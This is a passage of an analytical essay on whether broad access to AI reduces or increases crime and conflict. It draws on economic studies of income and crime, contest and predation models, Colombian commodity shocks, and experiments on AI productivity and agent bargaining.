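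Other studies found no effect. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month without conditions. *The Impacts of Guaranteed Basic Income on Crime Perpetration and Victimization* (Aaltonen, Kaila and Nix, 2025) compared them with 173,222 others and ruled out even a 5% reduction in the share whom police suspected of a crime. There was room for a reduction, since a fifth of the recipients had been suspects in the two years before. However, the payment roughly equalled the benefits that the others were already getting, and it raised disposable income by only about 13%. The experiment therefore shows that removing the conditions from a benefit doesn't reduce crime, but it is a much poorer test of the theory of need, which concerns people who have nothing to live on.

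Evidence from lotteries is harder to dismiss. Cesarini and colleagues matched lottery winners in Sweden and the United States to records of convictions and imprisonment. In Sweden, 3.77% of players were convicted of a crime within seven years. Winning $100,000 had no detectable effect on this rate, and Cesarini and colleagues could rule out a reduction of more than 0.11 percentage points, or about 3% of the original risk. They also found no effect on imprisonment in the United States, and no effect among players with very low incomes or a high predicted risk of crime. A big win also moves someone ahead of their neighbours, so the result is as much a problem for theories that explain crime by rank as for those that explain it by need.

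### Why benefits reduced crime and lottery prizes did not

Part of the difference may come from who received the money. Lottery players are on average better off than disabled young adults from poor families, and even a poor Swede can usually get help with food and rent. Losing an income may also affect people differently from gaining one, because someone who signed a lease expecting a monthly payment still owes the rent when the payment stops.

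Cesarini and colleagues prefer to explain it by the conditions attached to benefits. SSI stops when a recipient goes to prison, and if he serves more than twelve months he has to file a new application. Someone who still receives SSI therefore has more to lose by committing a crime, whereas a lottery winner keeps his prize even if a court convicts him.

This explanation supports the hopeful view of AI more than it first appears to. A fraudster who turns to honest bookkeeping with an AI model would lose that income in prison, so he would be more like an SSI recipient than a lottery winner. The explanation gives less hope that sharing out AI's profits as unconditional cash would reduce crime, unless the money went to people who would otherwise be destitute.

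Timing also matters. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith found that the effect of losing SSI at 18 on crime was at least as large during the recession of 2007 to 2012 as in the first years after the loss. By then many people in the comparison group had lost their benefits too, so the difference in current income had shrunk. Some of those removed had probably learned to live by crime, or had a criminal record that put employers off. If AI first eliminates entry-level jobs for young people and brings cheap goods and new work ten years later, some people who turn to crime in between may continue even then.

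### Which of these crimes resemble AI misuse

Evidence from whole societies only weakly supports the premise that relative advantage drives predation. Unequal countries often have more violence, but the link is unreliable once researchers account for poverty or stable differences between countries, and gangs or rich targets could explain it without envy. There is better evidence that giving money to people in need reduces some crimes, though it comes from particular groups and the results vary. None of this evidence is about AI, and some of the crimes studied resemble AI misuse far more than others.

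| Crime | What it shares with AI misuse | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, forgery and identity theft | Deceiving people for money, often at a distance | Passing a bad cheque takes little skill and reaches one victim at a time |
| Shoplifting and burglary | Taking for money | The thief has to be where the goods are |
| Robbery | Taking by threat, as in online extortion | The robber has to face his victim |
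| Gang killings | Organised groups competing for criminal income | Guns, territory and local recruits matter most |
| Assault | Malice, as when someone uses AI to torment a former partner | It is physical and often impulsive |

The cross-country studies mostly cover the crimes least like AI misuse, especially homicide and robbery. They also assume that offenders and victims live in the same society. A fraudster with an AI model can write to companies on another continent, and his country's Gini doesn't measure the gap between him and them. Inequality between countries might matter more for such crimes, but none of these studies measured it.

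The SSI study is closer, because it includes fraud and identity theft and shows that people commit them partly out of financial need. It also allows a rough estimate of how much relieving that need could reduce crime. If losing about $10,000 a year raises charges for money-making crimes by 60%, then restoring the money in time would cut them by about 38%, since 160 charges would become 100. That estimate is generous for AI, because a free chatbot is not worth $10,000 a year to most poor people. It also applies only to offenders as badly off as the young people in the study.

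## What equal access does to a contest

Economists who study conflict use simple models to examine how much effort people put into beating or robbing one another, and how that effort changes when everyone's tools improve. In these models, equal tools can increase fighting, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the tools are for and who had them before.

### Two firms and one contract

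The kitchen-fittings firm and its rival are competing for a contract that would bring $100,000 in profit, and the loser won't recover what it spent on its bid. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula for such contests. In its simplest form, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a firm that spends $30,000 against its rival's $10,000 has a 75% chance of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, call the general version the workhorse of their field, and other economists have used similar formulas for advertising, sport and lobbying.

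To bring in AI, multiply each firm's spending by the strength of its tool. If firm 1 spends x₁ with a tool of strength a₁, and firm 2 spends x₂ with a tool of strength a₂, firm 1 wins with probability

a₁x₁ / (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂).

Each firm wants to maximise its expected profit, which is the prize times its chance of winning, minus what it spends. With equal tools, the chance of winning depends only on how much each firm spends. If both spend $20,000, one of them can spend another $1,000 and raise its chance from 50% to 51.2%, which is worth about $1,200, so it will spend more. If both spend $30,000, another $1,000 is worth only about $800, so they will cut back. They settle at $25,000 each, where an extra dollar of spending adds a dollar to expected winnings.

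The same reasoning works for unequal tools. With a prize of 100, firm 1 stops adding money when 100·a₁a₂x₂ / (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)² equals 1. Firm 2's condition is the same, but with x₁ in place of x₂ in the numerator, so both firms spend the same amount, 100·a₁a₂ / (a₁ + a₂)². If firm 1's tool is four times as strong as firm 2's, each firm spends 16.

| Tools | Each firm spends | Firm 1 wins | Firm 1's expected profit | Firm 2's expected profit |
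|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, however strong | $25,000 | 50% | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Firm 1's is four times stronger | $16,000 | 80% | $64,000 | $4,000 |

The critics of wide access are right about the case where AI makes both firms ten times better at writing bids. Each firm still spends $25,000 and wins half the time, and the client has far more to read.

If only firm 1 had the tool before, giving it to firm 2 raises total spending from $32,000 to $50,000. Both firms had been holding back, because firm 2 could do little to change the result and firm 1 didn't need to spend more. With equal access, firm 2 gains $21,000 in expected profit and firm 1 loses $39,000. Someone who thinks firm 2 deserved a fair chance may find the extra $18,000 of spending reasonable, but it is hard to call this a reduction in competition.

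The price of the tool matters too. Suppose neither firm has it and it costs $10,000. If firm 2 doesn't buy, buying raises firm 1's expected profit from $25,000 to $54,000. If firm 2 does buy, buying raises firm 1's expected profit from $4,000 to $15,000. The same is true for firm 2, so both buy and each expects $15,000, which is $10,000 less than if the tool had never existed. This loss equals the tool's price, so it shrinks as AI gets cheaper and disappears if the tool is free.

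### More entrants and less luck

Wide access may also change how many people compete. With n equal entrants, total spending is the prize times (n − 1)/n. For a $100,000 contract, two firms spend $50,000 in total and ten spend $90,000. Each of the ten spends $9,000 for an expected profit of $1,000. If writing a serious bid used to take a specialist whom only two firms could afford, cheap AI could bring in the other eight, and the firms would then spend most of the contract's value competing for it. The client might still benefit from a wider choice.

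In the general version of the formula, economists raise each side's spending to a power m, which measures how much spending, rather than luck, decides the winner. When m is close to 0, the result is nearly a lottery, and when m is 1, the chance of winning is proportional to spending. For values up to 1, each of two equal firms spends m times $25,000. So if AI helps the client compare bids more accurately and m rises from 0.5 to 1, total spending doubles from $25,000 to $50,000, even though neither firm has gained on the other. Spending could also fall if AI makes every bid look equally polished and the client chooses almost at random, because expensive bids would no longer be worthwhile. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimate of m for any real conflict, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

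Some tools help whoever is in the right. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) represents a court's ability to tell a true claim from a false one as an advantage in the strength of the honest side's evidence. In this model, if both sides in a lawsuit get the same AI lawyer, their gains cancel and they spend as much as before. But if AI helps the judge check documents, so that each dollar spent on the true claim counts for as much as four spent on the false one, the honest side wins 80% of the time and both sides spend less.

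Skaperdas and Vaidya also warn against treating all effort in contests as waste. Employees competing for a promotion may do useful work, and rival athletes entertain the crowd. Skaperdas and Vaidya reserve the term "pure conflict" for cases in which nobody outside the contest benefits. Two firms that improve their kitchen designs to win a contract are more useful than two that write false reviews of each other.

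### Producing or taking

In Tullock's model, the prize exists whatever the contestants do. In real life, people also make things, and they have to divide their time between making their own and taking other people's. Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas and others modeled this choice in the 1980s and 1990s.

In a simple model, two neighbours each have 100 hours a month to divide between work and fighting. An hour of work produces $10 worth of goods, but each neighbour can take the other's goods, and each ends up with a share of their combined output equal to his share of the fighting. Fighting includes guarding, so a shopkeeper who sits up all night with his stock is fighting too.

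With m equal to 1, each fights for 50 hours and works for 50. Together they produce $1,000 and take home $500 each. If one moved an hour from work to fighting, his share of the $1,000 would rise by half a percentage point, or $5. But total output would fall by $10, and his half of that loss would also be $5, so he has no reason to change.

For any value of m, let g be the share of time each neighbour spends fighting and A what he would produce if he worked all the time. Per unit of extra fighting time, he gains m/(4g) of their joint output, which is 2(1 − g)A, and loses half of the production he gives up, or A/2. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives g = m/(1 + m), which does not depend on A. If AI doubles what an hour of work produces, an hour of fighting also captures twice as much. Both neighbours now take home $1,000, and both still fight for 50 hours. So the critics' claim can hold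 even when everybody gets much richer, though most people would welcome the extra $500.

Now suppose the neighbours have unequal resources, one with 120 hours and the other with 80. Each still fights for 50 hours, total output is still $1,000, and each still takes half. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to gain from working relative to taking, so it spends a larger share of its time fighting and catches up. Unequal resources do not increase the total amount of fighting in this example, which is compatible with the weak link between inequality and crime across countries.

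Unequal productivity does increase fighting. Suppose only one neighbour has an AI model and produces $40 an hour while the other still produces $10. Each hour the productive neighbour spends fighting costs him $40 in lost output, so he fights for only about 42 hours. The other loses only $10 an hour, so he fights for about 83 hours and takes two-thirds of their combined output. The productive neighbour ends up with about $830 and the other with about $1,670. If both have the model, each fights for 50 hours and takes home $2,000. Total fighting falls from 125 hours to 100, and even the neighbour who gave up his advantage more than doubles his income.

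Sharing a tool that helps only with production reduces fighting and benefits both sides, whereas sharing the tool in the contract example, which helped only in the contest, raised total spending and hurt its owner. A general-purpose AI model helps with both production and the contest. Wide access is therefore most likely to reduce fighting where people who would otherwise lack the model would use it mainly for work, and least likely where they would use it mainly to compete.

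Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that the less productive side does better under fairly general assumptions, and they think this helps explain why kings and knights lived better than the peasants who fed them. Skaperdas and Vaidya add that people may refuse a better technology, even a free one, if becoming more productive weakens them against their neighbours. They mention the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century but which was not widely used until the eleventh.

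### What protection changes

Most people in a modern economy don't have to fight for everything they produce. Suppose that a share s of each neighbour's output is secure and only the rest is open to taking. The same calculation then gives

g = (1 − s)m / ((1 + s) + (1 − s)m).

When m is 1, the share of time each neighbour spends fighting is half the insecure share of his output. If nothing is secure, he fights half the time. If half of his output is secure, he fights a quarter of the time, and if 90% is secure, a twentieth. Protection reduces fighting because it leaves less to take and makes work more attractive, since the worker keeps more of what he makes.

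In this model, equal gains in productivity still don't reduce fighting, but better protection does. Doubling output without protection raises each neighbour's income from $500 to $1,000 and leaves the fighting at 50 hours. Securing half of the output without raising productivity increases his income only to $750, but cuts the fighting to 25 hours. The model therefore gives more support to the argument that wide access helps defenders than to the argument that prosperity weakens the wish to do harm.

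Under the same formula, a small loss of protection can do a lot of damage. If attackers use AI to find new ways into systems and the secure share falls from 90% to 80%, the time spent fighting doubles from 5 hours to 10. A well-protected society could therefore see a large proportional rise in predation even though most of its property remained safe.

The formula also leaves out the cost of protection. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) cites a 1999 estimate that criminals in the United States took wealth worth more than 5% of national income a year, and that the total burden of crime exceeded 15%. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that property is secure only where the state has long invested in courts and policing, and that this security is probably easier to destroy than to build. If AI improves protection, it may do so slowly.

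A contest can also be expensive when nobody fights. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe two parties who can either fight over an insecure income or settle. If the income is $100,000 and open conflict would destroy half of it, parties who expect to fight spend $12,500 each on arms. Parties who expect to divide the income according to their strength spend $25,000 each, because there is more to gain. They are still better off, with $25,000 each after paying for the arms instead of $12,500, but they have spent half of the income on weapons they didn't use. If giving everyone powerful AI produced a stable balance between attackers and defenders, a count of successful attacks would leave out most of its cost.

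### When honest work pays better than theft

AI's productivity gains leave the incentive to steal unchanged only if the rewards of work and theft rise together. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people choose crime much as they choose a job, by comparing what each option would bring them and allowing for the risk of punishment. A fraudster who could work as a bookkeeper has a reason to stop sending false invoices if AI raises his legal earnings faster than it raises what he can steal.

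Becker treats the rewards of work and crime as fixed, but they change when many people switch between the two. If many people turn to crime, for example, more thieves share the loot and fewer people produce anything to steal. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2011) built a model in which wages, profits and the number of thieves all adjust to one another.

In a simple example, a town has 100 people who can either work for $1,000 a month or steal, and the owners of its machines and buildings receive another $100,000 a month. If n people steal, together they take n/(150 + n) of the town's income, a formula from one of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's examples. People move between work and theft until both pay the same. A worker keeps 150/(150 + n) of his wage. A thief gets 1/(150 + n) of the town's income, which is the owners' income plus the wages of everyone who still works. The two are equal when n is the owners' income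 divided by the wage, minus 50. At the start that makes 50 thieves, which is far too high for a real town, but the example is only meant to show the direction of the changes.

| Effect of AI | Number of thieves | Share of income stolen | What each worker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25% | $750 |
| Wages and owners' income both rise by 25% | 50 | 25% | $938 |
| Only wages rise by 25% | 30 | 17% | $1,042 |
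| Only owners' income rises by 25% | 75 | 33% | $667 |

Equal gains don't change the amount of theft, as in the model of the two neighbours. Gains to labour reduce theft, while gains to capital increase it. When only the owners' income rises, workers earn the same wages but end up poorer than before AI because more people steal from them. The owners keep about $83,000 whether the gain goes to them or to the workers, up from $75,000 at the start.

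In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's full model, technical progress in an industry with a lot of machinery and few workers draws resources away from industries that employ many. Those industries release more workers than the growing one will hire at the old wage, so wages fall and theft becomes more attractive. This can happen even if the new technology isn't designed to replace workers. In one of their numerical examples, a 5% improvement in the machinery-heavy industry raised the country's total output, but larger improvements lowered it, and large enough ones left both workers and owners worse off.

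The amount of theft therefore depends heavily on how a government shares out the gains. A payment that everyone receives, whether or not they work, doesn't change the choice between work and theft, so the model predicts no effect on crime. This fits the evidence from lottery prizes in Sweden, which had no detectable effect on convictions, but not the reduction in property crime after Alaska's yearly dividend. A wage subsidy makes work more attractive relative to theft. In the example town, a 10% subsidy funded by a tax on the owners reduces the number of thieves from 50 to 35. The owners still end up slightly better off, with about $75,800 instead of $75,000, because they lose less to theft.

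### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia's civil war was a good test of the difference between gains to labour and gains to capital, because coffee needs many workers, oil needs few, and no single Colombian municipality can affect the world price of either. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2008) combined these prices with records of attacks, clashes and deaths in about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. They checked whether violence changed more in places that produced more coffee or oil when prices changed. Armed groups recruited mostly from rural workers, and the right-wing paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the official minimum wage, so joining one was to some extent a choice of job.

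Dube and Vargas published the final version of their study in 2013. Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, and wages and working hours fell with them in the areas that grew it. This led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more deaths in the average coffee municipality, compared with municipalities that grew no coffee. For oil, rising prices increased violence instead. A 137% rise between 1998 and 2005 led to 14% more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality. The boom increased local governments' revenue, and armed groups stole from it. Dube and Vargas cite a press report that the mayors of six oil towns had given one paramilitary group control of more than half of their towns' budgets.

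Other explanations fit less well. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in coffee areas, which counts against the idea that ruined coffee farmers turned to coca and attracted drug gangs. Massacres also increased, which is hard to explain if local officials were hiring paramilitaries just to guard the oil. The pattern also held for other goods. Violence fell when sugar, bananas, palm oil or tobacco became more valuable, and rose when coal or gold did.

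Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, pooled 46 natural experiments from around the world and found that price changes had no effect on conflict on average. The average combines opposite effects, since higher prices for farm goods reduced conflict in the regions that produced them, while higher oil prices increased it. Anyone who asks whether economic growth reduces violence will probably get an answer close to zero unless they specify whose income grows.

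### Whether AI resembles coffee or oil

AI can raise the value of labour or of capital, and sometimes the same person is affected by both. The jobless programmer who uses AI to find clients abroad gains much as a coffee picker did when coffee prices were high. If those clients later replace him with a model, the gain goes to them and to whoever owns the computers that run it.

Dal Bó and Dal Bó expect basic education to reduce conflict by making labour more productive, provided that it improves people's ability to work more than their ability to steal. An AI tutor could well meet the same condition for someone learning to repair boilers. That is much more doubtful for someone learning to write convincing business letters, because that skill is about as useful for fraud as for bookkeeping.

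Evidence that AI had raised wages would not by itself show that it reduces predation. If wages in the example town rise by 10% and the owners' income by 50%, the number of thieves rises from 50 to 86, and each worker keeps about $700, less than before his raise. Dal Bó and Dal Bó obtain a similar result for the short run, when machines can't move between industries. An oil boom may then raise everyone's wages and still increase conflict, because it raises the amount there is to steal by more. The useful measure is therefore pay relative to total income, above all in the jobs open to people who might otherwise turn to crime. Average pay is a poor substitute, because it can rise mostly through raises for senior engineers.

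Online crime makes the comparison even less favourable, because a fraudster can steal from firms on other continents while his honest wage depends on local jobs. If AI enriches those firms but does little for his town, he has more reason to commit fraud.

The prediction also depends on whether people or software do the stealing. Dal Bó and Dal Bó show that gains to capital increase predation only if predation uses more labour, relative to capital, than the economy as a whole. Guerrilla warfare clearly does, and so did most fraud when a person had to write every letter. Suppose that ten fraudsters each made $3,000 a month, and that one of them can now take in the whole $30,000 with AI agents. A job at $3,500 might have tempted any of the ten away, but it won't tempt the one who remains, who does as much damage as all ten did. Higher wages are therefore likely to reduce crimes that still need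 many people, such as moving stolen money through other people's bank accounts, more than crimes that software can carry out almost alone.

### Self-interest, fixed prizes and conscience

The people in these models care only about their own income. Some real people also care about beating a particular rival, which makes contests more expensive. If the owner of each kitchen-fittings firm would pay $50,000 to avoid the humiliation of losing to the other, each has $150,000 at stake instead of $100,000 and spends $37,500 on the bid. Participants in laboratory versions of Tullock's contest routinely spend more than the formula predicts. Yet Tullock noticed that spending in some real contests, such as those for political favours, appeared to fall well short of what the winners stood to gain. One possible reason is that each extra dollar matters less when the prize is large.

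AI can also make the prize larger. If it makes the contract worth $200,000, each firm spends $50,000 on its bid instead of $25,000, and its expected profit also doubles. The firms are better off even though they compete harder, so higher spending alone doesn't show that access has done harm. Firms don't get this gain when the prize can't grow, as with first place.

Conscience, by contrast, limits predation. Most people who could rob a neighbour don't, even when nobody would catch them. Skaperdas and Vaidya represent this restraint as a norm about how much weapons count when people divide insecure property. At one extreme is what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "cross-my-heart" society, where people split things evenly no matter who is armed, so nobody arms. Such a society could receive powerful AI with little increase in predation, while one that already divides things by force would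 use it to fight.

Self-interest alone can't always sustain such a norm. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, it survives only if fighting would destroy at least half of what the parties are fighting over. If 80% would survive, one side can buy a single weapon, defeat its unarmed neighbour and take that 80%, rather than the 50% it would get from an even split. Online theft destroys very little, because stolen money keeps its value. People in small communities can still uphold the norm by punishing anyone who breaks it, because they will meet that person again, but a fraudster who writes to strangers in another country will probably never meet his victims.

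## Whether equal access gives equal capability

The contest models describe a tool only by its strength, so two firms with the same tool are equally capable by definition. In practice, two firms with accounts at the same AI company can differ greatly in capability. One may pay for a better model or run a thousand copies of it, and its staff may be better at telling good answers from bad ones. If such differences are large, wide access equalizes capability much less than both its supporters and its critics expect.

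### Cheaper computing helps everyone at once

Training an AI model to a given level of performance costs less each year, because chips get cheaper and researchers find more efficient methods. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given level. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, which helps the largest developers too.

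Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's test score rises by 10 points whenever its developer spends ten times as much or computing becomes ten times as efficient. A university group has $1 million to spend and a company has $100 million.

| Efficiency of computing | University group's score | Company's score |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 60 |
| 10 times better | 50 | 70 |
| 100 times better | 60 | 80 |

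At first only the company can reach 60 points. Once computing is a hundred times as efficient, the university group can also reach 60, but by then the company has reached 80 and its lead is the same size as before.

The value of those 20 points depends on the task. If a score of 60 is enough to check invoices without error, the company's extra points add nothing. Pilz and colleagues call such a limit a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, bigger budgets brought almost no improvement, and developers with smaller budgets caught up. In lawsuits and high-speed trading, however, the reward comes from beating an opponent, so even a tiny lead can pay very well.

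The example holds both budgets fixed, which favors the university group. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. If the company in the example quadrupled its budget every year while the university group's stayed the same, the company's lead would grow by about 6 points a year.

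However, most people rent AI systems rather than train their own. A shop with a cheap subscription can use a system that cost its developer more than the shop will ever earn. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out renting, which can make users far more equal than developers are, as long as developers sell everyone their best models.

### Whether people have agents, how good they are and how many they run

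An AI agent carries out a task for its user, such as finding a supplier and agreeing a price, where a chatbot would only give advice. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which people can be unequal once agents are common. Some people will have no agent. The agents people do have will differ in quality, meaning speed, reliability, disposition and access to databases as well as intelligence. People will also differ in how many agents they can run at once, partly because individuals and small organisations may be unable to afford a large "swarm".

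The number of agents may matter most when they bargain or litigate on someone's behalf. A person using a chatbot has to read its answers, so their time limits how much they can use it, and rich people have no more hours in the day than poor people. Delegation removes that limit, so someone with enough money can have ten thousand agents working while they sleep.

Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's deposit, and each side can run AI agents on the case for $5 each. The tenant has $50 to spend, enough for 10 agents, and the landlord has $5,000, enough for 1,000. Some legal work is a search, such as looking for a decisive flaw in the other side's papers. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of finding one, the tenant has about a 10% chance of success, while the landlord is almost certain to succeed. If the price then falls to 5 cents, the tenant can run 1,000 agents and will almost certainly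 succeed too. The landlord can now run 100,000, but this hardly improves his chances. A real search would probably need more agents, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things.

Other legal work consists of responding to the other side's filings. If the tenant's agents have to answer every objection the landlord's agents file, they are outnumbered a hundred to one at either price. A judge who limits how much each side may file would help the tenant more than a cheaper model would.

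*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. A supplier might have an equally good agent, but Walmart can learn what suppliers will accept from thousands of negotiations, while the supplier sees only its own. The argument that having more agents gives an advantage still rests mostly on reasoning, because the main bargaining experiments vary the quality of agents, not how many each side has.

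### Tasks on which AI narrows the gap

Most experiments on AI at work have found that weaker workers gain more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Some of the results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average.

| Workers | Average effect of AI | Who gained more |
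|---|---|---|
| 444 professionals doing writing tasks | Quality up by 0.45 standard deviations, time down by 0.83 | Weaker writers |
| 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more problems solved per hour | Novices and less skilled agents, at 30–34% |
| 758 management consultants, on tasks that suit AI | Quality up by more than 40% | The weaker half, at 43% against 17% |
| 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

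People who work for the same firm tend to have similar schooling, so these experiments could not show whether AI narrows the gap between people with more and less education. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 and gave each of them an email from an imaginary boss. Participants had to use several documents to work out what was going wrong in the business, then reply with a proposed solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, both groups improved and the gap fell to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size.

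Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked participants to explain the problem in their own words and recall details of the case. The less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than the less educated participants who had not, so they had learned something. But they scored 0.200 standard deviations below the more educated participants who had used it. AI had largely equalised the work people handed in, but had equalised what they could do alone to a lesser degree.

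A gap can also narrow because the best workers get worse. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied customer-service staff at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen group. Those with low customer ratings improved the most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem within three days. The assistant seems to have disrupted the best workers' routines for handling several chats at once, and they left customers waiting longer.

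### Work in which stronger people gain more

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half received unlimited access on WhatsApp to an AI mentor built on GPT-4, and the others received a standard business guide. Over the next two months, the mentor had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than most earned nearly 10% less because of it, while those who had been doing better may have earned about 15% more, though the evidence for this gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss.

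Otis and colleagues first thought the struggling owners had asked about harder problems. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops this explanation and attributes the difference to which advice the owners acted on, since the two groups asked similar questions and received similar answers. The mentor offered three to five suggestions at a time, so much of the owners' task was choosing well among them.

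School pupils in Sierra Leone show a milder version of the same pattern. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes, half of which used Google's AI tutor in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. These classes gained an average of 0.258 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries, though the margin of error is wide. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation higher a pupil had started. If that relationship is linear, a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. The weaker pupil would then have learned slightly more than without the tutor but fallen further behind the stronger one.

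*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation for these conflicting results. AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or handles tasks it does reliably well. It widens gaps or does harm when users must decide for themselves what to accept. The management consultants did both kinds of task. *Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) notes that, on a task the AI handled badly, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who worked without it. The tutor in Sierra Leone also fits this explanation, because it mostly asked questions and seldom gave solutions, which left the work to the pupil.

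The explanation does not fit every result. Cruces and colleagues mention a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the experienced ones gained most, the opposite of what the experiments with developers found. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked people to teach themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Skill at questioning a model and checking its answers predicted who benefited, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or did worse. Giving participants conceptual maps of the subject made their results more equal, so fairly simple help may reduce some of the inequality that remains after access.

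These results complicate the hope that AI will draw people out of crime. Writing a false invoice is a short, well-defined task, the kind where AI helps the least skilled most. Running a business is much closer to the Kenyan case, where the owners who most needed money did worse. If both patterns hold more widely, access to AI will help an unskilled fraudster write well sooner than it will help him run a successful business. A salaried job with clear tasks looks more promising, since it resembles the Argentine experiment. GPT-4 is also an old model, and an agent that does the work itself might spare a struggling owner some of the choices that went wrong.

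### Bargaining through stronger and weaker models

When two people send agents to haggle over a price, one side's gain is mostly the other's loss. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of such haggling with real goods. The company interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each $100, and let AI agents trade for them without consulting them further. In two of the four runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

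For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented its owner and for $38 when Haiku did.

The people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by either model almost exactly 4. Relative deprivation requires people to see that they are worse off, so such gaps could cost them money for a long time without causing resentment. But the participants were colleagues trading household items, and people might watch a car dealer's agent more closely.

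In simulations, the seller's agent matters more than the buyer's. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real products such as cars and electronics. When the weak GPT-3.5 was selling, the discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buying agents, but when it was buying, the discount varied by 14.9 points depending on which model was selling. Giving every shopper a better agent may therefore help them less than it seems.

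A stronger model doesn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the best never did, so access to a good model protected people from the worst mistakes. But how the two sides split the gains depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable it was. As a seller, Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains against other companies' models.

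The split depended most on how patient the researchers told each agent to be. People who write their own instructions might therefore get unequal results from identical agents. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them. The results were at least as unequal as when people bargained in person, and they varied with who had written the instructions. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so it is still unclear which instructions help.

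### Prices and lags in late 2026

Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI ability is falling about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) vary widely. In one, the cost of solving mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one test but only about 3-fold on another, so some skills become cheap much later than others.

Falling prices give everyone at least a basic agent sooner, but they don't change how many agents one person can run relative to another. A household that spends $20 a month on AI and a firm that spends $20,000 can both buy 13 times as much of last year's capability, but the firm still buys a thousand times as much as the household.

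Estimates of how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones also depend on the test. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag since January had averaged four months on its index of general ability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train for questions they have seen, so the lag in real use may be longer than public scores suggest.

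These comparisons also leave out models that the public can't use. Leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released, and they sometimes limit a new model to approved customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. The gap between a laboratory and its ordinary customers is therefore wider than the gap between closed and downloadable models.

A four-month lag hardly matters for a task with a ceiling, because once the cheap model is good enough, it stays good enough. In a contest, the advantage from that lag can last indefinitely. A trader whose model is always four months ahead of everyone else's keeps his advantage, even though each model he uses becomes common within months.

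### What the same access can and cannot equalise

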